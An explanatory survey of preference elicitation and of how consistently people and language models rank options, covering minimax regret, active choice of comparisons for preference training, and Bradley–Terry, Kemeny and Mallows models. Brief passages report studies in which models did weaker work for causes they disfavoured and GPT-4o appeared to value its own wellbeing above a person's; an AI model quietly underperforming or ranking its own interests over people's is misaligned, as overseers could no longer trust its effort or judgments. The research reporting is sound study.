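To find J's worst case, the program compares it with every other flat across the whole range of values. J costs £500 more than G and saves 30 minutes. If a minute is worth only £10, the time saved is worth £300, so Dana would lose £200 by taking J instead of G. She could lose at most £20 by taking J instead of H, so J's *maximum regret* is £200. No other flat has a smaller maximum regret, so the program would choose J if it had to decide now. *RIGA* (2023) calls this smallest maximum regret the minimax regret.

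To choose a question, it can use the *current solution* strategy, which *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) extends to a broader family of utility functions. The strategy considers only the recommended alternative and the rival responsible for its worst case. Here, the program asks whether Dana prefers J or G:

- If she prefers J, a minute is worth at least £16.67, and J is her best flat.
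- If she prefers G, a minute is worth at most £16.67, and G is her best flat.

Either answer reduces the minimax regret to zero. A program that treated every value from £10 to £30 as equally likely and maximised information gain would ask about a trade at £20 a minute instead, because that splits the range in half. If Dana's answer showed a value below £20, the program still couldn't choose between G and J.

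The drawback is that the program has learned little about Dana. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret on one set of options doesn't generally mean low regret on another. If Dana prefers J and a new flat appears at £1,500 a month and five minutes from work, the new flat is better only if a minute is worth more than £20 to her, so the program has to ask again. Regret also requires utilities whose differences are meaningful, so a program can't calculate it from an ordinal ranking.

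*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports that this approach found nearly optimal plans for randomly generated decision problems after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown parameter. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that, on synthetic data, questions designed to minimise worst-case regret led to lower regret than questions designed to maximise worst-case utility, but took more computation.

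### Savings in practice

According to the Stanford course, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the cost of collecting answers, but the course cites no study for this figure. It also describes a program that asked a person which of two trajectories they preferred in a driving simulator. The program chose questions that would rule out many possible weights whatever the answer. The simulated car learned to stay in its lane after 30 questions and to avoid collisions after 70.

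Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on how much active choice helps. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the number of comparisons needed in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model that generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The algorithm asked about the pair on which these predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with 200,000.

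This tenfold saving is the combined effect of choosing the comparisons and updating the model as the answers arrived. The answers came from a larger AI model trained on human feedback, which simulated people's choices using the Bradley–Terry model that the algorithm was fitting. Real people may not follow Bradley–Terry so closely. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

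Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several ways of choosing pairs from a pool of responses by 30 models. An AI judge supplied the preferences. They used each resulting set of comparisons to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters, and separately to train a reward model. These are some of the improvements in benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

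| How the method chose each pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be very good, one likely to be very bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always the same small and large model, assuming the large one wins | 0.137 | 0.100 |

A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large expected difference in quality did better than one fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. But three standard active methods, including those in the second and third rows, did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to training on pairs of similarly good responses, which gave the model a weak signal. Always pairing responses from the same two models worked best for fine-tuning and required no judge, but it produced a poor reward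 model. A comparison that reveals a lot about the judge's preferences may therefore be a poor training example.

Even choosing pairs with large predicted differences in quality doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks prompts with varied responses, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference. The models were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons without a separate reward model, and new comparisons were collected as training progressed. Across models with up to seven billion parameters, this active choice had no consistent advantage over random choice. In one setting, judged by GPT-5-mini, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the model trained on actively chosen pairs. Active choice also made each cycle of choosing pairs and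 updating the model take about twenty times as long.

The one exception was the small model Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed during training on random pairs, losing much of its general ability. Active choice largely prevented this. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, with three runs per setting, and all their judges were AI models. Their results may differ from ActiveUltraFeedback's partly because all their responses came from the model in training, while ActiveUltraFeedback drew on thirty models, so there was probably less to gain from choosing among the responses.

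### Questions with predictable answers

An efficient method asks a question only if earlier answers don't already imply the answer. Whatever the agent replies, some ordering will fit all the answers, so the method can never find a contradiction. Binary insertion and Jamieson and Nowak's basic method both work this way. If Dana answered every question by tossing a coin, the program would still finish with a consistent ranking. Consistent answers collected this way are therefore no evidence that she has consistent preferences.

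Honest mistakes stay hidden for the same reason. If Dana wrongly says that a new flat is worse than the middle one, binary insertion then compares the new flat only with those in the lower half, never with those in the upper half, where it belongs.

Testing an agent therefore requires questions whose answers the program can already predict. If Dana ranked ten flats by tossing a coin, then tossed it again to answer ten more questions about pairs from that ranking, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with the ranking every time. Those ten questions add almost half to the minimum of 22, and if she passes, they don't change the ranking. If the program asked about all 45 pairs, coin tosses would produce a consistent set of answers about once in 9.7 million attempts.

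Repeating an earlier question is a weaker test, because Dana may remember what she said and repeat a mistake. To check whether i is better than j, Jamieson and Nowak propose comparing both with several other alternatives. Each alternative that loses to i but beats j counts as a vote for i, and the reverse counts as a vote for j. They tested this on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. The method used about 15% of the comparisons and disagreed with 31% of the judgments. The map itself disagreed with 23%, so using so few comparisons added fairly little error. Adding a third dimension lowered the map's disagreement only to 21%, and some of the judgments may have been mistaken.

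Redundant questions can also test the model class. Under weighted sums, H can never be Dana's best flat, so the regret method didn't offer it. If the program asked about H anyway and she preferred it to both G and J, her answers would show that her preferences don't fit a weighted sum of rent and travel time. A narrower model class fixes more answers in advance, so the program should check more of them.

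### When to stop

*RIGA* describes a simple stopping rule, which is to ask questions until the minimax regret falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, the program stops only when its recommendation is necessarily optimal. A higher threshold can reduce the number of questions. Before Dana compared G and J, the wrong flat could have cost her £200 a month, so one more question was clearly worthwhile. It probably wouldn't have been if she could have lost at most £2.

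Worst-case rules can lead to many questions about unlikely possibilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* notes that its program found nearly optimal plans but needed further questions to prove that they were nearly optimal. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses expected loss instead. If every value from £10 to £30 a minute is equally likely, choosing J over G without asking has an expected loss of only about £33 a month. However, someone has to justify the probabilities, as with counting completions.

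Neither rule lets Dana predict how long the questioning will take. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* points out that minimax regret bounds the loss once the answers are in, but doesn't bound in advance the number of questions needed to reach a given loss. A program may therefore need a limit on the number of questions as well as a threshold.

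A regret of zero also depends on correct answers and the right model class. If Dana misread the question about G and J, the program would calculate zero regret and sign for the wrong flat. Since a lease is hard to undo, the program should ask a few questions whose answers it can already predict before signing, and keep asking if any of her replies differs from its prediction.

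## How consistent people and language models are when tested

Consistency tests depend on redundancy, so experimenters ask far more questions than they would need to find a ranking. They also need to know how random answers would score, because a test reveals very little if random answers usually pass it.

### People choosing from budgets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, and a computer varied the exchange rate between the accounts. Only one account paid out, with a 50% chance for each. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and the person received their earnings from it.

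The choices averaged 0.881 on Afriat's index, where 1 means full consistency, so the average person may have wasted up to about 12% of their money. About 23% of people never violated the generalised axiom, apart from tiny slips of the mouse. 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659, and all of them violated the axiom. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones.

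Scores averaged 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for people aged 65 and over. In the version published in 2014, Choi and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in consistency is associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the index measures something that matters outside the experiment.

A high score doesn't show that the choices were sensible. Someone who always puts everything into the same account scores 1, because her choices fit an ordering that values only that account. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so she often buys the more expensive points when the cheaper ones are just as good.

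To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and calculated the index again. The average fell to 0.733, and only 2% of people still had no violations. Some of the fall occurred because doubling the number of choices makes the test stricter, not because people treated the accounts differently. Still, many people's choices fit some ordering, but none that treats two equally likely accounts alike.

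People are also fairly consistent outside budget experiments. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, cite studies which found that human choices, including moral ones, are transitive if the test allows for some variation in the answers. They also note that people sometimes reverse their moral choices when the wording or the order of the options changes.

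### Language models choosing from budgets

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave similar budget problems to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, with 100 simulated subjects per model in each of two kinds of task. All four models scored significantly higher on Afriat's index than simulated random choosers.

A computer program can meet that standard easily. One that always spent half its money on each good would score 1 without evaluating any of the bundles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and finds that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. The survey also notes that these tests treat part of a prompt as a budget and the generated text as a purchase, and it isn't obvious that the theory still applies.

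### Cycles, swapped options and opposite questions

Direct comparisons allow more varied tests. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, had ten models judge which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and how pairs of events were related in time. They measured three kinds of consistency:

- *Transitivity* is the share of random groups of five items whose comparisons contain no cycle.
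- *Order invariance* is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item after the two items swap places in the prompt.
- *Negation invariance* is the share of cases in which the model picks the other item when the question is reversed, for example from "more coherent" to "less coherent".

These are some of the results for summaries, in percent:

| | Transitivity | Order invariance | Negation invariance | Agreement with human judges |
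|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88 | 58 | 66 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 60 | 51 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 93 | 73 | 85 | 73 |
| Coin tosses | 12 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The figure of 12% comes from counting. Five items form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 120 of them are rankings. (The paper gives the number of possible sets for K items as 2ᴷ, which must be a slip.)

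All four models are far above chance on transitivity, but Mistral-7B is close to chance on order invariance and negation invariance. It may be choosing by position. A model that always picks the first option will score 100% on transitivity if the experimenter draws every pair from the same list and keeps the items in list order, because its choices will rank the items in that order. The same model will score zero on order invariance and negation invariance. A high transitivity score is therefore weak evidence of consistent preferences unless the experimenter has also tested the pairs with the options swapped.

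All ten models became less transitive on summaries when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-chat-v2's transitivity fell from 93% to 79%, although it agreed with the human judges slightly more often than before. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model applies a different standard to each comparison when it reasons afresh each time. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer models behave differently.

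### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation, and checked how well the utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fitting.

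The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of random groups of three outcomes. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers for three pairs are cycles.

One ranking fits nearly all of these comparisons, but many of them must have been easy. A model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact without having settled values. Three random outcomes from such a varied list will often differ greatly in value, so the overall cycle rate could be low even if the model ranked similar outcomes erratically.

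Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to estimate how models trade one good for another. GPT-4o appeared willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These estimates assume that the utility of saving N lives in a given country is a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

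e^(difference in b ÷ a).

A difference of 0.23 in b gives an exchange rate of about 1.26 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. A slight preference for one country can therefore look like a very large bias if the model barely responds to the number of lives. The paper reports that the curves fit closely, but a nearly flat curve can also fit closely.

### Forced choice and option order

Models give different answers when they can call two options equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from different countries on two scales. GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but on a four-point scale without one, a hierarchy of countries appeared, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues.

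GPT-4o is not unusual in this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A utility function fitted to forced choices would not have shown how often the models were neutral.

It is less clear which set of answers reflects a model's real preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, even though its pattern of choices shows a preference. On this view, training has taught the model to give the neutral answer, and forced choices reveal the underlying preference. But the forced choices could also reflect a tiebreaker that would never affect a decision if the model could decline to choose. Neither experiment can distinguish these explanations. In practice, the forced answers matter most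 when a model has to choose, as it might when allocating scarce medical supplies.

Mazeika and colleagues found that even the most capable models sometimes picked the same letter after the options were swapped, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. This is what we would expect if GPT-4o valued the car at around $3,000.

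They also report that the fitted utilities predict other comparisons much better after averaging over both orders. This is weaker evidence, because averaging removes the effect of position whether that effect comes from indifference or from a failure to compare the options.

The order in which options are presented can have a much larger effect when the comparison is difficult. Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model compared them at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 in all.

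A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets when the researchers took the model's more likely answer on each pair as its judgment of which violation was worse. Random answers would pass this test about once in 400 attempts. When the researchers required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of those 26, a single ranking fitted the answers in only one of the two orders. In the other 18, the swap changed the ranking or, where no ranking fitted, the cycles in the answers. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in the original order and as the second least serious in the reverse order. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

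When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. Each of those four put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but the averaged rankings didn't match the rankings from the individual sets. Their conclusion that averaging had created an illusion of order seems too strong, because four models would have been very unlikely to arrive at nearly the same ranking if their answers had been pure noise. More plausibly, the models share a real but weak tendency, which the order and details of a question can easily outweigh. An average may then describe a model's tendency well but predict its next answer poorly.

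### Extending the preferences to new cases

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes based on those of Mazeika and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each outcome. They then had each model compare all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed if no version won less often than a worse one.

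Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Random choices would pass about 0.2% of the time. The models could tell which versions were better, because they chose the better one 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Yet GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, passed only 41% of the tests. Its failures amount to cycles, in which the model prefers a better version of A to A, A to B, and B to the better version of A.

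The test is too strict because a single small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, even if a curve that moves in only one direction would fit the results well. It is also too lenient because a model passes if the improvements don't affect its choices at all. Its win rate then never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80%, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend in only 58% of the tests. It therefore passed at least 22% of the tests without clear evidence that the improvements affected its choices.

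Ajayi and colleagues did not find that consistency increases with size, as Mazeika and colleagues had claimed. These are the pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, in contrast to its effect on the older models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But it doesn't help every newer model, since GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 80% to 71% with reasoning on. The comparison by size is also less direct than it looks, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

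A model that answers on a person's behalf must also be consistent across questions. Suppose a model reads Dana's description of what she wants, then estimates separately that flat A is worth £1,100 a month to her and flat B £900. If asked how much compensation she would need to accept B instead of A, it should answer £200 a month. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether numerical judgments like these agree and concludes that they are not self-consistent.

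### One ordering or several

Inconsistent answers might come from one ranking plus random errors, or from several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven openly available models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were about facts (city populations and the half-lives of isotopes). In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should sacrifice.

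If a model gave each item one hidden score and made the same kind of errors on every item, then whenever it usually chose A over B and B over C, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models' answers departed from this pattern by more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

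Most of these departures are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' model, which doesn't require the pattern because it allows some outcomes to have more variable utilities than others. Their model does rule out cycles in what a language model usually chooses, such as the one with the athlete. But with so many repeated comparisons, even small departures can be statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may instead contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time. In the car dilemmas, a single ranking fit the answers of Gemma 4 31B, while it took the equivalent of nearly five to fit those of DeepSeek-R1 14B and about 2.6 to fit answers collected from many people. The extra rankings are not necessarily competing values, because it also took nearly five to fit OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, and cities have only one correct ranking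 by size.

### Whether models act on their preferences

Mazeika and colleagues' best evidence that models have real preferences comes from outside the original A-or-B questions. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical predictors, on a model's internal activity as it processed a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so information about an outcome's value was present before the model compared it with anything. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar when the questions were asked in seven languages, reworded, relabeled, or preceded by long software logs.

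The utilities also predicted some free-form answers, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes.

The answers are probably not arbitrary, because they persist across so many settings. But a model could produce all these results by using information about which outcomes people tend to value, even if it had no goals of its own. It would need to represent that information internally, and its answers would be stable and fairly consistent.

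Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the comparisons left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

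AI judges that weren't told which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An explicit instruction to make an effort produced work that the judges preferred 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to do better.

The consequences sometimes mattered. When success would fund something generally harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the weaker work may be a mild form of refusal.

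Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour, and a model may not treat an imaginary sponsor as a real incentive. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' measured preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict a model's recommendations better than its effort.

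## Inference from answers that contain errors

People and language models both contradict themselves, so a program that stopped at the first contradiction would rarely learn much. Suppose Dana is choosing a flat and says she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ordering fits all three answers. The program can change the fewest answers needed to make an ordering fit, or it can use a statistical model in which any answer might be a mistake.

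### Changing as few answers as possible

A *feedback arc set* is a group of arrows that includes at least one arrow from every cycle. Deleting the whole group leaves no cycles, so if all the statements are strict, the remaining ones are consistent. A *minimum* feedback arc set is one with as few arrows as possible. For Dana's cycle, one arrow is enough, and any of the three will do:

- Deleting C ≻ A leaves the order A, B, C.
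- Deleting A ≻ B leaves the order B, C, A.
- Deleting B ≻ C leaves the order C, A, B.

The minimum number of changes needed to make the answers consistent is the same whether a program reverses answers or deletes them. After a program deletes as few answers as possible, some ordering of the options fits all the remaining answers. Each deleted answer contradicts that ordering, because otherwise the program could have kept it, so reversing the answer makes it agree.

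*Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* points out that the smallest repair is often not unique. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes a more cautious rule for choices that contain mistakes. The rule keeps a preference for x over y only if every alternative that beats x also beats y, and x beats every alternative that y beats. Dana's preference for A over B fails because C beats A but doesn't beat B. Her other two preferences fail in the same way, so the rule leaves all three flats unranked.

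Asking again can break the deadlock. Suppose the program asks Dana about each pair five times, and she chooses A over B four times, B over C four times and C over A three times. The *Kemeny ordering* is the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers:

| Ranking | Answers contradicted about A and B, B and C, C and A | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 + 1 + 2 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 1 + 4 + 2 | 7 |

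The other three rankings contradict at least eight answers each, so the Kemeny ordering is A, B, C. *Learning to Order Things* (2011) applies the same principle to documents. It combines several sources of preferences, such as the rankings of different search engines, into one graph with weighted arrows, then looks for the order that agrees with it most.

Checking whether a list of answers is consistent is quick, but finding the smallest set of answers to delete to make it consistent is NP-hard. One answer can belong to many cycles, so a program that breaks the cycles one at a time may delete far more answers than it needs to. There are also too many rankings to try them all. Richard Karp included this problem, known as the feedback arc set problem, in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems, and Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it remains NP-hard even when the agent has compared every pair once.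 In practice, a program can repair each strongly connected component separately, because every cycle lies within one. A long list with a few small contradictions is therefore often manageable.

There is also a statistical argument for changing as few answers as possible. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, trace it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 imagined voters making independent mistakes about a true ranking. Suppose each of N answers is wrong with the same probability p, which is below one half. If a ranking contradicts d of the answers, the probability of getting those answers when that ranking is true is

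pᵈ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

The answers are most probable under the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them, which is the Kemeny ordering. If Dana is wrong 20% of the time, her fifteen answers are 16 times as probable under the ranking A, B, C as under B, C, A.

The weak point is the assumption that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Dana is much more likely to make a mistake when comparing two similar flats than when comparing a penthouse with a damp basement.

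### Errors that depend on how close two alternatives are

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which an agent makes more mistakes when the alternatives are closer in value. Each alternative has a true score. Whenever the agent compares two alternatives, it forms an impression of each, equal to the true score plus a random error, and chooses the one with the higher impression. In the standard version, the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution.

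The Bradley–Terry model is very similar. If A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that the agent chooses A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo published the model for chess in 1928, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It also relates the model to Thurstone's, which follows if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, because its errors are then approximately normal. If the impression is instead the strongest of those stimuli, the errors have a different distribution, and the Bradley-Terry model follows. The two models usually give similar results when fitted.

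In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(s(A) − s(B)), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose Dana chooses A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, chooses B over C in 8 of 10, and never compares A with C. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answers:

L = p(A beats B)⁸ × p(B beats A)² × p(B beats C)⁸ × p(C beats B)².

Suppose an agent, Dana, chooses A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.8. Each choice has odds of 4 to 1, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap between A and C is ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16, which gives odds of 16 to 1. The model therefore predicts that Dana would choose A over C 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 95%.

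Transitivity alone implies only that A is better than C. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often Dana will choose A over C, but with ten answers per pair the prediction is very uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this probability runs from 64% to 99%. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that scores can become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. This is partly because uncertainty accumulates along a chain of comparisons, so the gap between A and C is less certain than the gap between A and B.

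Fitting the scores is much easier than finding a Kemeny ordering because the log-likelihood has a single peak, which a program can reach by adjusting one score at a time. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a version of this procedure that is sometimes over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's original.

### When a direct comparison disagrees

Now suppose Dana compares A with C ten times and chooses A only six times. The model can't fit all three results, because the gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C. The best fit is a compromise:

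| Pair | Dana's answers | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 64% |
| B over C | 80% | 64% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% |

The fitted model does match the number of times Dana chose each flat. She chose A 14 times, and the expected number under the model is 6.4 + 7.6 = 14. Hamilton and colleagues show that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores always have this property.

The mismatch may be due to chance. By a standard test, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in 18 even if Dana's answers followed the model exactly. If she had compared each pair 100 times and the percentages had been the same, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

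Thurstone's model wouldn't fit those answers either, because A beats C less often than A beats B. This breaks the pattern that Chawla and colleagues tested in language models. Dana's answers might break the pattern if A and C differ in ways that are hard to weigh against each other, or if she answered some questions with a different purpose in mind.

### Infinite scores

Suppose Dana chooses A over B ten times out of ten, and these are the only comparisons. The likelihood is p¹⁰, which is 0.62 for a gap of 3, 0.94 for a gap of 5 and 0.9995 for a gap of 10. It keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. An infinite gap would mean that Dana could never choose B. Ten answers aren't enough to establish this, because someone who chooses A only 90% of the time has a 35% chance of choosing it ten times in a row.

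Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite scores in 1957. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state it in two equivalent ways:

- However we divide the alternatives into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other.
- A chain of wins leads from every alternative to every other.

The estimated gaps between options are all finite only if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from each option to every other. Even if A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the gap between them is finite if B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A, because a chain of wins then leads from B back to A.

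This condition is almost the reverse of the earlier test for consistency. A set of strict statements is consistent only if no arrow has both ends in the same strongly connected component, while the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit only if all the alternatives are in one component. So the model has no finite best fit for an agent who makes only strict statements and never contradicts herself. The size of a gap is estimated from how often she contradicts herself.

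Dana has never compared flat F with anything, so any score for it fits her answers equally well, and more answers about the other flats won't help. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) shows that when the answers do follow the model, the estimated scores for a fixed set of alternatives approach the true scores if the comparisons link all the alternatives and the number of comparisons on every link keeps growing.

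*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* shows that a simple procedure based on graph theory can still analyse the data when some estimates don't exist. A more common solution is to add a *prior*, an assumption about how plausible different scores are before any answers arrive. Newman suggests assuming that each alternative's chance of beating an average alternative is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is mathematically the same as giving each alternative one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against it.

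With this prior, if A wins ten comparisons out of ten, the estimated gap is about 2.8, which gives A a 94% chance of beating B. If A wins a hundred out of a hundred, the estimated chance rises to 99%, because the imaginary results matter less as real ones accumulate.

*Ridge regularisation* has a similar effect. The program subtracts a penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared scores, from the logarithm of the likelihood, so it chooses a very large score only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty. The program can instead limit the scores to a fixed range. Bong and Rinaldo note that this guarantees an estimate but requires knowing the right range, which is often unrealistic. If A has won every comparison, the estimated gap will be as large as the range allows.

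A prior or a ridge penalty also gives F a score, but limiting the range of scores doesn't, because every score for F within the range fits the answers equally well. Newman's prior gives F an exactly average score. This might place F above C, but that ranking would come from the prior, not from anything Dana said. A program should mark such scores as assumptions before it signs a lease based on them.

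### Variation between whole rankings

The Mallows model describes variation between whole rankings instead of errors in separate answers. It has a central ranking and a number φ, above 0 and no greater than 1, that controls how far other rankings stray from it. The probability of a ranking r is

P(r) = φᵈ / Z,

where d is the number of pairs that r orders differently from the central ranking, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone has the central ranking. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

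Lu and Boutilier describe how such rankings could arise. A judge compares every pair and makes a mistake with probability p each time. If the answers contain a cycle, the judge throws them all away and starts again. The rankings that survive follow a Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p). For three flats with the central ranking A, B, C and mistakes 20% of the time, φ is 0.25, and the probabilities are:

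| Ranking | Pairs that differ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 61% |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 1 | 15% each |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 2 | 4% each |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1% |

A is above B in 80% of cases, B is above C in 80%, and A is above C in 91%. The last figure is slightly below the 94% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the first two.

Lu and Boutilier use the model to describe real differences in taste between people. Suppose these percentages describe a population of tenants. If one tenant says only that she prefers C to A, three rankings remain possible. Weighting each by how common it is in the population gives a 44% chance that she prefers B to C, compared with 80% for tenants in general. This resembles counting completions, except that counting treats all completions as equally likely.

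Fitting the model requires the total probability of all the rankings that agree with each person's comparisons. Lu and Boutilier prove that calculating this probability is #P-hard. When φ is 1, the calculation amounts to counting those rankings. They therefore use a sampling method, AMP, which builds a ranking by inserting one alternative at a time, allowing only positions that agree with the person's comparisons. AMP is generally approximate, but it is exact for some kinds of data, such as star ratings that sort films into groups without ordering the films in each group.

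Earlier methods could use only restricted kinds of evidence, such as complete rankings or each person's top few choices. AMP accepts any set of comparisons that contains no cycle. Lu and Boutilier use it to fit mixtures of Mallows models, in which each group of people has its own central ranking. They report reasonable running times with hundreds of alternatives and thousands of users.

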